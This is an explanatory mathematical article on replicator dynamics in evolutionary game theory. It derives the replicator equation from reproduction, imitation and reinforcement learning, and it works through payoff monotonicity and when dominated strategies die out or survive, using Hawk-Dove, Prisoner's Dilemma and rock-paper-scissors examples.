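# Replicator dynamics: how payoffs order growth, and when a population state is stationary

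## Populations, payoffs and the replicator equation

Replicator dynamics is a mathematical model of how the mix of behaviours in a large population changes when behaviours with higher payoffs spread. It is part of evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed in the 1970s to study animal conflicts and economists later used to study people who copy one another or learn from experience. The model's central differential equation, the replicator equation, sets the relative growth rate of each strategy's share of the population equal to that strategy's payoff minus the population's average payoff.

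In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price defined an evolutionarily stable strategy, roughly a way of behaving that a small group of deviants cannot displace. Their definition compares payoffs close to a given state but does not specify how a population changes over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978) described that change with the replicator equation in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*.

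### A population that plays a game

The population is so large that adding or removing one agent does not change the share using each strategy. Agents meet in random pairs, and each pair plays a symmetric two-player game, in which both players have the same n strategies and an agent's payoff depends only on its own strategy and its opponent's. The entry a_ij in row i and column j of the payoff matrix is what a user of strategy i earns against a user of strategy j.

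Hawk-Dove, the standard model of a contest over food or territory, is small enough to check every definition by hand. Two Hawks fight over the resource and injure each other, a Dove yields all of it to a Hawk, and two Doves share it. In the version below, every agent also has some income from elsewhere, which keeps all the payoffs positive.

| Payoff to | against Hawk | against Dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
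| Hawk | 1 | 5 |
| Dove | 3 | 4 |

The population state is the list x = (x_1, ..., x_n) of the shares of agents using each strategy. The shares are nonnegative and add up to one. With two strategies, one number describes the state, so let h be the share of Hawks and 1 − h the share of Doves. The support of a state is the set of strategies with a positive share.

The payoff u_i(x) of strategy i is its expected payoff against a random opponent from the population:

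u_i(x) = a_i1 x_1 + a_i2 x_2 + ... + a_in x_n.

A Hawk meets another Hawk with probability h, so it earns 1·h + 5(1 − h) = 5 − 4h on average. A Dove earns 3h + 4(1 − h) = 4 − h. These formulas assume a large population. If only one of ten animals were a Hawk, it would never meet another Hawk and would earn 5, while the formula with h = 0.1 gives 4.6.

The average payoff, ū(x), is the mean of the strategies' payoffs, weighted by their shares: ū(x) = x_1 u_1(x) + ... + x_n u_n(x). In the Hawk-Dove example it is 4 − 3h².

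A Nash equilibrium state is a state at which no strategy, in use or absent, earns more than the average payoff. This matches the textbook definition, in which every agent plays a best reply to the population. The average is a weighted mean of the payoffs of the strategies in use, so if none of them earns more than the average, none can earn less. Every strategy in use therefore earns exactly the average, and no absent strategy would earn more. At h = 1/3 a Hawk and a Dove both earn 11/3, so that is a Nash equilibrium state. The all-Dove population is not one, since a Hawk would earn 5 there and the Doves earn 4.

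A stationary state is one at which no share changes. Unlike the Nash condition, stationarity is defined only relative to a rule of motion.

### The equation from births

Taylor and Jonker assume that each individual uses one strategy all its life and that its offspring use the same one. There is no mating to mix strategies up. Let n_i be the number of individuals using strategy i, let N be the total, and let each type multiply at its own rate r_i, which may change as the population changes:

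dn_i/dt = r_i n_i.

Adding this up over all the types gives the growth of the whole population. Since n_i = x_i N,

dN/dt = r_1 n_1 + ... + r_n n_n = r̄ N, where r̄ = x_1 r_1 + ... + x_n r_n.

The share of type i is x_i = n_i/N, and the quotient rule gives its rate of change:

dx_i/dt = (N · dn_i/dt − n_i · dN/dt) / N² = (N r_i n_i − n_i r̄ N) / N² = x_i (r_i − r̄).

So far this is only bookkeeping, and it holds for any growth rates whatever. The game enters with the last step, in which Taylor and Jonker set the growth rate of each type equal to its payoff, r_i = u_i(x). Then r̄ is the average payoff, and the result is the replicator equation:

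dx_i/dt = x_i (u_i(x) − ū(x)).

Dividing the replicator equation by x_i gives the growth rate of strategy i's share, u_i(x) − ū(x). The average payoff ū(x) is the same for every strategy, so of two strategies in use, the one with the higher payoff has the higher growth rate. This property is called payoff monotonicity. A share is constant when it is zero or when its strategy earns the average payoff, so a state is stationary when all the strategies in use earn the same payoff.

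The total N has dropped out, so the equation tracks only shares, and a type's share can fall while its numbers grow. When six in ten animals are Hawks, Hawks earn 2.6 and Doves 3.4, so both types are multiplying. But the population as a whole grows at the rate 2.92, faster than the Hawks, so the Hawks' share shrinks.

The derivation treats shares as smooth functions of time, which, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, requires either an infinitely large population or an average over many populations. It also equates payoff with growth rate, which is a stronger assumption. Taylor and Jonker called exponential growth the simplest hypothesis and warned that other ways of turning fitness into growth might lead to other notions of stability. The derivation does not assume random pairing, so the payoff can be any function of the state, as when a driver's travel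 time depends on how many others take the same road.

Taylor and Jonker also worked out a version for populations that breed in separate generations. If u_i is the net number of individuals that each user of i adds per generation (−1 for one that dies childless), the new share is x_i(1 + u_i)/(1 + ū), and the change over one generation is x_i(u_i − ū)/(1 + ū). The direction of change is the same as under the differential equation, but the population moves in jumps, which can overshoot. They gave a three-strategy game in which a population near the equal mixture returns to it under the differential equation but can fail to return in the generational version.

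Schuster and Sigmund (1983) gave the equation its present name five years later, in *Replicator Dynamics*. It had already appeared in population genetics and in the study of chemical networks.

### The equation from copying

Nobody has to be born or die for the replicator equation to hold. Suppose that agents leave the population at a constant rate, one per head per unit of time, and that a new agent takes each one's place. The newcomer copies a user of strategy i with probability proportional to share times payoff. These probabilities must add up to one, so the chance of copying strategy i is x_i u_i(x)/ū(x). Strategy i gains users at that rate and loses them at the rate x_i:

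dx_i/dt = x_i u_i(x)/ū(x) − x_i = x_i (u_i(x) − ū(x)) / ū(x).

This is the replicator equation divided by the average payoff. Dividing every component by the same positive number changes how fast the population moves, but it still passes through the same states in the same order. At h = 0.1, the Hawk share rises at 0.063 per unit of time under the original equation and at about 0.016 under the copying version. Sandholm (2009), in *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*, calls the copying version the Maynard Smith replicator dynamic. It needs payoffs that are never negative and an average that is always positive, since otherwise the copying probabilities make no sense. It has the same form as the generation-by-generation formula, with payoff in place of 1 + u_i.

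A newcomer can follow this rule without knowing the payoff of every strategy in the population. In Sandholm's account, the newcomer picks an agent at random and copies that agent with a probability proportional to its payoff. If it does not copy, it picks again until it copies someone. Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024), in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, get the same equation from a simplified model of honey bees looking for a nest. A scout that has visited a site dances for a time proportional to the site's quality, and other bees go to the site of the first dance they come across. These bees never compare sites, but more of them go to good sites because the dances for those sites last longer and more bees come across them.

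The factor 1/ū comes from the repeated picking. If an agent picks only once, and keeps its old strategy when it does not copy, the original equation comes back exactly. To see this, scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and let the payoff itself be the probability of copying. Agents using other strategies make up a share 1 − x_i, and they switch to i at the rate x_i u_i. Users of i leave for any other strategy j at the rate x_j u_j. The net change is

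(1 − x_i) x_i u_i − x_i (ū − x_i u_i) = x_i (u_i − ū).

When everyone earns little, an agent who picks just one other agent as a possible model usually doesn't switch, so the population changes slowly. If agents instead keep picking until they copy someone, low payoffs no longer cause this slowdown.

Sandholm shows that with two populations, say buyers who only meet sellers, the two equations differ in more than speed. The divided version uses each population's own average payoff, so the two factors differ, and the populations follow different paths than under the original equation. In his example, Matching Pennies, one side wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. The original equation moves the populations around the equilibrium in closed loops, while the divided version brings them in to it.

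### The equation from one learner's experience

The list x can also describe a single player who uses strategy i with probability x_i. A change in x is then a change in the player's behavior. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, applied a 1950s learning model by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller to games. The rule is usually named after the economist John Cross. After playing strategy i and receiving a payoff u between 0 and 1, the player raises the probability of i by αu(1 − x_i) and lowers the probability of every other strategy j by αu·x_j, where the learning rate α is a small positive number.

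Suppose a player plays Hawk with probability h = 0.5, has α = 0.1, and has divided the Hawk-Dove payoffs by 5 to fit the scale. Playing Hawk against a Dove gives a payoff of 1 and raises h to 0.55. Playing Dove against a Hawk gives 0.6 and lowers h to 0.47. Every outcome, even a bad one, reinforces the action just played, and better outcomes reinforce it more.

The expected change in x_i adds up the cases. With probability x_i the player uses i and x_i rises, and with probability x_j it uses some other j and x_i falls:

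x_i · αu_i (1 − x_i) − x_i · α (sum of x_j u_j over all j other than i) = α x_i (u_i − ū).

This is the replicator equation multiplied by α, which follows from the same algebra as for the single-pick copying rule. Soma and colleagues use this correspondence to treat an imitating population as one learner, with each member's payoff as one sample of experience.

The expected change does not determine any one learner's path, because chance also moves its probabilities. In Börgers and Sarin's theorem, α shrinks towards zero while the number of plays grows in proportion, so the randomness averages out. As Garrido-Merchán (2026) states the result in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the learning process then converges to the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed finite stretch of time. The restriction to finite time matters. A learner with a fixed α at h = 1/3 has an expected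 change of zero, but each play still shifts its probabilities, so the theorem does not settle where it ends up. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, trace a long line of later work on learning algorithms to this result, most of it built on the replicator equation and its variants.

The theorem also concerns two players who each learn, rather than a single population, and this changes the outcome in Hawk-Dove. The limit is a pair of equations in which each player's payoffs depend on the other player's probabilities. If both start with the same probabilities, these stay equal and the two equations reduce to the single equation above. If one starts out slightly more likely to play Hawk, the gap widens, and over time that player's probability of playing Hawk approaches 1 while the other's approaches 0. A single population cannot split in this way,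 because its members have no separate roles.

### Two properties of the equation

**An absent strategy stays absent.** Follow a solution x(t) of the replicator equation and write g_i(t) for the growth rate u_i(x(t)) − ū(x(t)) along it. Payoffs are bounded, so g_i is bounded too. Strategy i's share obeys dx_i/dt = g_i(t) x_i, and the solution is

x_i(t) = x_i(0) · exp(G_i(t)), where G_i(t) is the integral of g_i from time 0 to time t.

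The exponential is always positive and finite, so x_i(t) stays zero if x_i(0) is zero and stays positive if x_i(0) is positive. The support therefore never changes, although a positive share can approach zero as t grows.

In an all-Dove population, a Hawk would earn more than the Doves, but h stays at 0 because there are no Hawks to reproduce or be copied. Similarly, the learner cannot be rewarded for something it never tries. Sandholm proves that absent strategies also stay absent under a wide class of dynamics based on imitation. Absent strategies can appear under rules by which agents work out the best strategy for themselves, and Hofbauer and Sigmund call the best known of these, the best response dynamics, innovative for that reason.

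**Adding a constant to a column of the payoff matrix leaves the replicator equation unchanged.** Column j holds the payoffs of all strategies against an opponent who uses j. An agent meets such an opponent with probability x_j whatever its own strategy, so adding c to every entry in the column raises every u_i(x) by c·x_j. The average payoff ū(x) is a weighted mean of the u_i(x), so it also rises by c·x_j, and the difference u_i(x) − ū(x) stays the same. Different columns can take different constants. Adding a constant to a row does change the equation, because it changes only one strategy's payoff. In the version divided by the average payoff, a column shift changes the speed, because it changes ū, but the path stays the same as long as the payoffs stay positive.

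### Hawks and Doves in motion

With two strategies the replicator equation shrinks to one line. The average payoff is h·u_H + (1 − h)·u_D, where u_H and u_D are the payoffs of Hawk and Dove, so u_H − ū = (1 − h)(u_H − u_D). The payoff difference is (5 − 4h) − (4 − h) = 1 − 3h, and therefore

dh/dt = h (1 − h)(1 − 3h).

The right-hand side is zero at h = 0, h = 1/3 and h = 1. It is positive between 0 and 1/3, so the Hawk share rises there, and negative between 1/3 and 1, so the share falls. Any population that starts with some of each type therefore moves towards one third Hawks.

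Column shifts also turn the textbook version of the game into the table above. In that version, two Hawks fight over a prize V at an injury cost C, and each expects (V − C)/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves get V/2 each. With V = 2 and C = 6, the Hawk row is −2 and 2, and the Dove row is 0 and 1. Adding 3 to both columns gives the table above. The equilibrium share of Hawks is V/C in general, and 2/6 here. Garrido-Merchán works through the case V = 2 and C = 4, in which half the population plays Hawk.

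Garrido-Merchán also notes that the population ends up with a lower average payoff than it would have with Doves alone. The same happens here. The average payoff is 4 − 3h², which is 4 when there are no Hawks and 11/3 when a third of the population are Hawks. If the population starts with a few Hawks among many Doves, the strategy with the higher payoff spreads at every moment, but the average payoff falls throughout.

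## Payoff monotonicity: the strategy that earns more grows faster

The replicator equation is payoff monotone, as are many other dynamics. Payoff monotonicity orders the growth rates of any two strategies, but with three or more strategies it does not by itself determine which shares rise.

### Growth rates and payoff differences

Any dynamic in which absent strategies stay absent can take the form

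dx_i/dt = x_i g_i(x),

where g_i(x) is the growth rate of strategy i. The shares always add up to one, so the growth rates, weighted by the shares, average zero. The dynamic is payoff monotone if, for any two strategies i and j in use, g_i(x) > g_j(x) exactly when u_i(x) > u_j(x).

For the replicator equation, logarithms show how far apart two growth rates are as well as which is higher. The derivative of ln x_i is (dx_i/dt)/x_i, which is the growth rate u_i − ū, and therefore

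d/dt ln(x_i/x_j) = (u_i − ū) − (u_j − ū) = u_i − u_j.

The average payoff cancels when we subtract the relative growth rate of strategy j's share from that of strategy i's. The ratio of i's share to j's therefore grows at a relative rate equal to i's payoff minus j's, so it rises while i earns more than j. Other strategies affect this ratio only through the payoffs of i and j.

In a Hawk-Dove game with two Hawks in every ten animals, a Hawk earns 4.2, a Dove earns 3.8, and the average is 3.88. Subtracting the average gives growth rates of 0.32 for Hawks and −0.08 for Doves, which differ by 0.4, just as the payoffs do. Per unit of time, the Hawks gain 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064 of the population and the Doves lose the same amount, 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064. The Doves' growth rate is closer to zero because there are four times as many of them.

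### Gaining share, beating the average and raising the average

With two strategies, the one that earns more always gains share, but with three, a strategy that earns more than another may not gain share. In the table below, the average payoff is 2.4. The last column gives the growth rates under a different rule, "imitate the better", in which an agent meets another at random and copies its strategy if the other earns more.

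| Strategy | Share | Payoff | Growth rate, replicator equation | Growth rate, imitate the better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 1 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 7 | +4.6 | +0.8 |

B earns twice as much as A but still loses share under the replicator equation, because C raises the average payoff above 2. Monotonicity only implies that B shrinks at a lower rate than A.

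A strategy that grows at a higher rate does not always gain a larger share of the population. If a tenth of the agents earn 6, half earn 5 and the rest earn 1, the average payoff is 3.5. The strategy that earns 6 grows at the rate 2.5, so its share is rising by 0.25 per unit of time. The strategy that earns 5 grows at the rate of only 1.5, but its share is rising by 0.75 because more agents use it.

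A dynamic is sign-preserving if strategies that earn more than the average grow and those that earn less shrink. The replicator equation is both payoff monotone and sign-preserving, but a payoff monotone dynamic need not be sign-preserving. Under imitate the better, a strategy's growth rate is the share of agents who earn less minus the share who earn more. This rule is payoff monotone, but Hofbauer and Sigmund note that a strategy gains share under it by earning more than the median payoff, rather than the mean as in the replicator equation. In the table the median is 1, so B gains share although it earns less than the average. A sign-preserving dynamic need not be payoff monotone either, because if two strategies both earn more than the average, the worse of them may grow faster. Sandholm writes that he knows of no intuitive restriction on the rules agents follow that would lead to sign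 preservation.

The average payoff does not have to rise either. It falls as Hawks spread among Doves, and as defectors spread in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In one such dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. If d is the share of defectors, a defector earns 5 − 4d on average and a cooperator earns 3 − 3d. Defectors earn more at every state, so d rises, and the average payoff, 3 − d − d², falls from 3 towards 1.

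Two effects add up to the change in the average:

dū/dt = (sum of u_i · dx_i/dt) + (sum of x_i · du_i/dt).

The first sum is the effect of agents moving between strategies with payoffs held fixed. Under the replicator equation it equals the sum of x_i(u_i − ū)², the variance of payoffs in the population, so it is never negative. The second sum is the effect of those moves on the payoffs themselves. At d = 0.1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first sum is about 0.32 and the second is about −0.53, because each new defector lowers the payoffs of the agents it meets.

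The average payoff rises if both players always receive the same payoff (a_ij = a_ji). An agent whose switch raises its own payoff then raises its opponents' payoffs by the same amount. These two effects are equal, so the average payoff rises at twice the variance of the strategies' payoffs. For example, if drivers earn 1 when they meet someone who keeps to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, and 60% keep left, then keeping left earns 0.6 and keeping right earns 0.4. The variance is 0.0096, and the average payoff of 0.52 rises at the rate 0.0192.

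Sandholm proves that the first sum is positive under every payoff-monotone dynamic, not just the replicator equation, unless the state is stationary. Strategies that gain share have higher growth rates than strategies that lose it, so by monotonicity they also earn more. Total gains in share equal total losses, so agents on balance move from lower payoffs to higher ones.

### Strictly dominated strategies die out

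Strategy i strictly dominates strategy j if i earns more than j at every population state. In a matrix game, one can check this by comparing the two rows entry by entry. Let c be the smallest difference a_ik − a_jk over all columns k, and suppose c > 0. The payoff difference u_i(x) − u_j(x) is a weighted mean of these differences, so it is at least c at every state.

Now start the replicator equation from a state where all strategies are in use. The logarithm of x_j/x_i falls at a rate of at least c, so

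x_j(t)/x_i(t) ≤ (x_j(0)/x_i(0)) · e^(−ct).

Since x_i(t) is never more than 1, x_j(t) itself is at most (x_j(0)/x_i(0)) · e^(−ct). The dominated strategy dies out exponentially.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a defector earns 2 more than a cooperator against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so c = 1. If 99% of the population cooperates at the start, the share of cooperators at time t is at most 99e^(−t), which is below 1% after about 9.2 units of time. The proof requires some defectors at the start, because a population of only cooperators never changes. The proof also holds if the dominating strategy i is itself dying out, in which case j disappears faster than i.

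Once a dominated strategy becomes rare, another strategy may lose the only opponents it did well against. In the following game, A and B both strictly dominate C, but neither dominates the other.

| Payoff to | against A | against B | against C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoff of B minus the payoff of A is x_A + x_B − 3x_C = 1 − 4x_C, so A may outgrow B at first. But C dies out, and once its share has fallen below one eighth, B's payoff exceeds A's by at least one half, so A dies out too. The same argument works for any number of rounds.

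*Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) uses the same identity where no such elimination is possible at the outset. It considers two populations and an equilibrium in which each population uses a single strategy. In each population, it tracks the logarithm of the ratio between its equilibrium strategy's share and each rival's, and finds an open region of starting states from which both populations converge to the equilibrium.

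The dominance has to be strict, because a weakly dominated strategy can survive. A strategy is weakly dominated if another earns at least as much against every opponent and more against some. Suppose that against A, B and C respectively, A earns 2, 2 and 1, B earns 2, 2 and 0, and C earns 1, 1 and 0. A weakly dominates B, and ln(x_A/x_B) grows at rate x_C, the difference in their payoffs. But A strictly dominates C with c = 1, so from equal shares x_C is at most e^(−t), and ln(x_A/x_B) can rise by at most 1. A therefore ends up at most e times as common as B, which leaves B with at least 27% of the population. *Evolutionary selection against iteratively weakly dominated strategies* (Bernergård and Mohlin, 2019) gives conditions under which payoff-monotone dynamics do select against such strategies, and applies them to price competition between two firms and to first-price auctions.

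### The wider class of payoff-monotone dynamics

The proof of strict dominance also works for other dynamics if growth rates are continuous and strategies with higher payoffs have higher growth rates, including strategies that are absent. An absent strategy's growth rate is the one it would have at a vanishingly small share. If i strictly dominates j, the difference g_i(x) − g_j(x) is positive at every state, including those at the edge of the state space. Because the state space is closed and bounded, this continuous difference has a positive minimum, which replaces c in the proof.

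Economists defined this class several times around 1990, almost always under a different name. *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2011) lists relative monotonicity (Nachbar, 1990), order compatibility (Friedman, 1991), monotonicity (Samuelson and Zhang, 1992) and payoff monotonicity (Hofbauer and Weibull, 1996). Sandholm's "monotone percentage growth rates" is another name for the same property. All these dynamics have the same stationary states as the replicator equation.

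A simple way to build a payoff-monotone dynamic is to apply an increasing function f to each payoff:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f(u_i) − f̄), where f̄ = x_1 f(u_1) + ... + x_n f(u_n).

Viossat interprets u_i as a material gain, such as food or money, and f as the function that converts this gain into fitness. Since f is increasing, a strategy with a higher payoff has a higher growth rate. If f is linear, the dynamics reduce to the replicator equation, up to a constant factor in speed.

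Imitation also produces payoff-monotone dynamics if an agent's chance of meeting a strategy equals that strategy's share of the population. *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Imitation Dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) describes imitation in two steps: a revising agent meets one other agent at random, then decides whether to copy it, with a bias towards higher payoffs. The share cancels in the growth rate, so payoffs alone determine which strategies grow faster. But real imitators may look at several agents before they choose, and then the share need not cancel.

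In a version of one of their examples, an agent meets three others, lists the strategies they use, picks one from the list at random and adopts it with a probability equal to its payoff. A strategy with a share of 1% appears on the list about 3% of the time. The list then usually has two entries, so the agent picks the rare strategy about 1.5% of the time, one and a half times its share. If A always earns 0.5 and B always earns 0.45, B's growth rate when rare is about 1.5 × 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.175, so B spreads although A strictly dominates it. The flows between the two strategies balance at a stable mixture of about 61% A and 39% B. B would survive with any payoff above two thirds of A's.

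The rule in this example keeps agents switching even when all strategies earn the same, so a strategy's rarity can easily outweigh its payoff. Mertikopoulos and Viossat's main theorem covers rules by which agents compare payoffs before they switch. Under these rules, a population can settle only at a Nash equilibrium state, where no strictly dominated strategy is in use, so a dominated strategy can survive only if the population keeps cycling. They show that this can happen in games based on rock-paper-scissors with an added "feeble twin", a copy of one strategy that always earns slightly less. Monotonicity also fails when agents assemble a strategy from traits of several agents. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) shows that under logarithmic fitness, the growth rates can even reverse the order of the payoffs.

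Hofbauer and Sandholm had already found that rare strategies can have an advantage under rules that do not rely on imitation. They prove in *Survival of dominated strategies* (2011) that a strictly dominated strategy survives in some games under any dynamic that meets four mild conditions. One condition is that a best reply absent from the population must enter it. Mertikopoulos and Viossat explain why this condition matters. A strategy that enters at a positive rate from a share of zero has an infinite growth rate, so by continuity a rare strategy that is almost a best reply grows very fast and may outgrow a slightly better but more common one.

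A payoff-monotone dynamic can also eliminate a strategy that no other strategy dominates. Viossat (2008), in *Evolutionary dynamics may eliminate all strategies used in correlated equilibrium*, adds a fourth strategy to a rock-paper-scissors game in which, for example, a win earns 0.1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The fourth strategy earns −0.2 against each of the other three and 0 against itself, and the others earn −0.1 against it. In the only Nash equilibrium state, everyone uses the fourth strategy. But if the population starts close to the cycle from rock to paper to scissors, most agents use the same strategy at any given time and earn about 0, while the fourth strategy earns −0.2 and dies out under the replicator equation. Viossat proves that, if the payoff for winning is small enough, the same happens under any payoff-monotone dynamic whose growth rates vary smoothly with the state and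 continuously with the payoffs. Growth rates depend on payoffs against the current population, in which the equilibrium strategy never has enough users to do well.

### Ordering mixtures as well

A mixed strategy p uses each strategy k with probability p_k. Its payoff is the mean of the u_k weighted by these probabilities, and its growth rate is likewise defined as p_1 g_1 + ... + p_n g_n. This is the growth rate of the weighted geometric mean of the shares. A dynamic is aggregate monotone if mixed strategies with higher payoffs always have higher growth rates, and those with equal payoffs have equal growth rates.

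Payoff monotonicity requires this only of pure strategies, the ones agents in the model use. In the table above, a mixture of A with probability 5/6 and C with probability 1/6 earns 2, the same as B. Its growth rate under the replicator equation is (5/6)(−1.4) + (1/6)(4.6) = −0.4, which matches B's. Under the imitate-the-better rule, the mixture's growth rate is −0.2 and B's is +0.4, so that rule is not aggregate monotone.

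Samuelson and Zhang introduced aggregate monotonicity in *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games*, and they found that it leaves almost no freedom. For a single population the reason takes only a few lines. At a given state, let H be the strategy with the highest payoff and L the one with the lowest, and suppose the two payoffs differ. Any other strategy i earns something in between, so some mixture of H and L, with weight λ on H, earns exactly u_i. By aggregate monotonicity i has the growth rate of that mixture, λg_H + (1 − λ)g_L. As λ is a linear function of u_i, all the growth rates lie on one straight line:

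g_i = b + k·u_i, with k = (g_H − g_L)/(u_H − u_L) > 0.

The growth rates average zero, so b = −kū, and therefore

dx_i/dt = k(x) · x_i (u_i(x) − ū(x)).

This is the replicator equation multiplied by a speed factor k(x), which may vary with the state x. In the copying version with repeated picking, k = 1/ū.

The same formula can be derived without using mixtures. In *Excess payoff dynamics in games*, Alós-Ferrer and Hofbauer (2022) consider rules under which the change in a strategy's share depends only on the state and on that strategy's own excess payoff, d_i = u_i − ū. They assume this dependence is continuous, the same for all games, and sign-preserving. If there are at least three strategies and all are in use, every such rule is the replicator equation run at a speed that depends on the state.

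The proof treats the state x as fixed. Let y_i = x_i d_i, and let φ_i(y_i) be the change in strategy i's share. The y_i add up to zero, and so must the changes. If y_i = y for one strategy i, y_j = −y for another strategy j, and the rest are zero, then φ_i(y) = −φ_j(−y). This holds for every pair i and j, so with three or more strategies all the φ_i must be the same odd function φ. If three of the y_i are a + b, −a and −b, and the rest are zero, then φ(a + b) = φ(a) + φ(b). A continuous function with this property is linear, so φ(y) = ωy, and sign preservation makes ω positive. The change in strategy i's share is therefore ω·x_i·d_i.

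The argument fails with two strategies because there is no third strategy to absorb the difference. Alós-Ferrer and Hofbauer give the rule dx_i/dt = (x_i d_i)³ as a counterexample. In a given two-strategy game, this rule moves the population in the same direction as the replicator equation, but it multiplies the speed by (x_i d_i)², which depends on the payoffs as well as the state.

### Strategies that only a mixture dominates

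A strategy can be strictly dominated by a mixture even if no pure strategy dominates it. Suppose there are two kinds of opponent, left and right. Strategy T earns 1 against left and 9 against right, B earns 9 against left and 1 against right, and M earns 4.5 against both. M earns more than T against left and more than B against right, but an even mixture of T and B earns 5 against both.

The replicator equation eliminates M. With p as the dominating mixture and i as the dominated strategy, the logarithm to follow is

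w = p_1 ln x_1 + ... + p_n ln x_n − ln x_i.

The rate of change of w is the payoff of p minus the payoff of i, which is at least some positive constant, so w grows without limit. The terms p_k ln x_k are never positive, so ln x_i must go to minus infinity.

Payoff monotonicity alone is not enough for this proof, because it does not compare i with a mixture. Viossat shows how the result can fail under the dynamic with f(u) = √u. Suppose nearly all opponents play left for a long time, then nearly all play right for equally long, and so on. Over a full cycle, the average of f is (√1 + √9)/2 = 2 for both T and B, but √4.5, or about 2.12, for M. M therefore takes over the population although it is strictly dominated, because the square root gives a higher average for its steady payoff than for payoffs that alternate between 1 and 9.

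A dynamic is convex monotone if a mixture that earns more than a pure strategy always has the higher growth rate too. In *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (1996), Hofbauer and Weibull prove that under such a dynamic every strictly dominated pure strategy dies out if all strategies are in use at the start. The condition is also close to necessary. When growth rates are functions of current payoffs, any dynamic that violates it allows a strictly dominated strategy to survive in some game.

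Dynamics built from an increasing function f are convex monotone exactly when f is convex. Viossat worked out the opposite case of concave f, where mixed strategies dominated by a pure strategy die out. A mixed strategy dies out when the product of the population shares of the pure strategies it uses, each raised to the probability it gives that strategy, goes to zero.

| Shape of f (increasing) | Pure strategy dominated by a pure one | Pure strategy dominated by a mixture | Mixture dominated by a pure strategy |
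| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | dies out | dies out | dies out |
| Convex, not linear | dies out | dies out | can survive |
| Concave, not linear | dies out | can survive | dies out |

The last column matters even if no agent ever randomizes. In one of Viossat's examples, A earns 3 against A and 0 against B or C, B earns 3 against B and 0 against A or C, and C earns 2 against A or B and 1 against C. C strictly dominates the even mixture of A and B. Under the replicator equation, or with any concave f, the product x_A·x_B therefore goes to zero, so A and B cannot both keep a substantial share.

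The opponents in the example with T, M and B switch on a fixed schedule, but a single population can generate the switching by itself. Hofbauer and Weibull's construction adds a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors. One set of payoffs that satisfies their conditions for the square root gives 9 for a win, 4.5 for a tie and 1 for a loss. The fourth strategy earns slightly more than 4.5 against each of the other three and 0 against itself, while the others earn a little against it. An even mixture of rock, paper and scissors earns 4.83 against each of the three, so it strictly dominates the fourth strategy.

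The direction of the spiral depends on whether the tie payoff is above or below the average of the winning and losing payoffs. Since 4.5 is less than (9 + 1)/2, the population spirals in to the equal mixture under the replicator equation, and the fourth strategy dies out. Taking square roots of the payoffs reverses the order, since 2.12 is greater than (3 + 1)/2, and populations near the cycle from rock to paper to scissors spiral outwards. Close to the cycle, most agents tie and earn 4.5, and the fourth strategy can earn slightly more. If its advantage is small enough, it survives from an open set of starting states.

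### Separate generations

In *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, Dekel and Scotchmer (1992) found that a strictly dominated strategy can survive under the replicator rule itself when generations are separate. Payoffs are numbers of offspring, and strategy i's share of the next generation is x_i u_i/ū. Their game is rock-paper-scissors with an added strategy D. A win gives 2.35, a tie 1 and a loss 0, and D earns 1.1 against each of the three original strategies. An equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors earns 3.35/3, or about 1.12, against each of them and also does better than D against D, so it strictly dominates D.

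Along the cycle, where at most two of the three strategies are common, the average payoff never exceeds 1.0875. D earns 1.1 there, so it grows whenever it is rare. Some other strategy earns more than D, but too few agents use it to raise the average much. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that, if D is present at the start, it dies out only when the other three strategies start with exactly equal shares.

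In continuous time the same payoffs would eliminate D. There, the logarithm of the ratio of two shares changes at rate u_i − u_j, whereas under the generational rule it changes by ln u_i − ln u_j each generation. Because the logarithm is increasing, a strategy dominated by a pure strategy still dies out. But the logarithm is also concave, and Viossat notes that the generational rule therefore behaves like a concave f in continuous time.

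Adding a constant C to every payoff weakens this effect. The constant makes no difference in the continuous replicator equation, but here it acts as a background fitness that shrinks the proportional differences in fitness between strategies. With D absent, the cycle in this rock-paper-scissors game attracts nearby states only if (C + 1)² is greater than C(C + 2.35), that is, if C is below about 2.9. For large C, ln(C + u) is nearly linear in u, and Cabrales and Sobel (1992) proved that a large enough C eliminates the dominated strategy in any given game, although no single C is large enough for all games.

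D also disappears if agents can inherit mixed strategies and every mixture is present at the start. An agent that randomizes evenly among rock, scissors and paper then has more offspring than a D user in every generation, and its offspring randomize in the same way. When only pure strategies are heritable, no individual uses the mixture that dominates D. Dekel and Scotchmer also let some agents inherit the rule of playing a best reply to the previous generation, but these agents need not drive out a dominated strategy.

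### A weaker condition for Nash equilibrium

Some results about the replicator equation don't depend on the order of the growth rates. Weibull (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, calls a dynamic weakly payoff-positive if, whenever some strategies earn more than the average, at least one of them has a positive growth rate. A sign-preserving dynamic meets this condition. So does a payoff-monotone one, because the highest-earning strategy has the highest growth rate and the rates of the strategies in use average zero.

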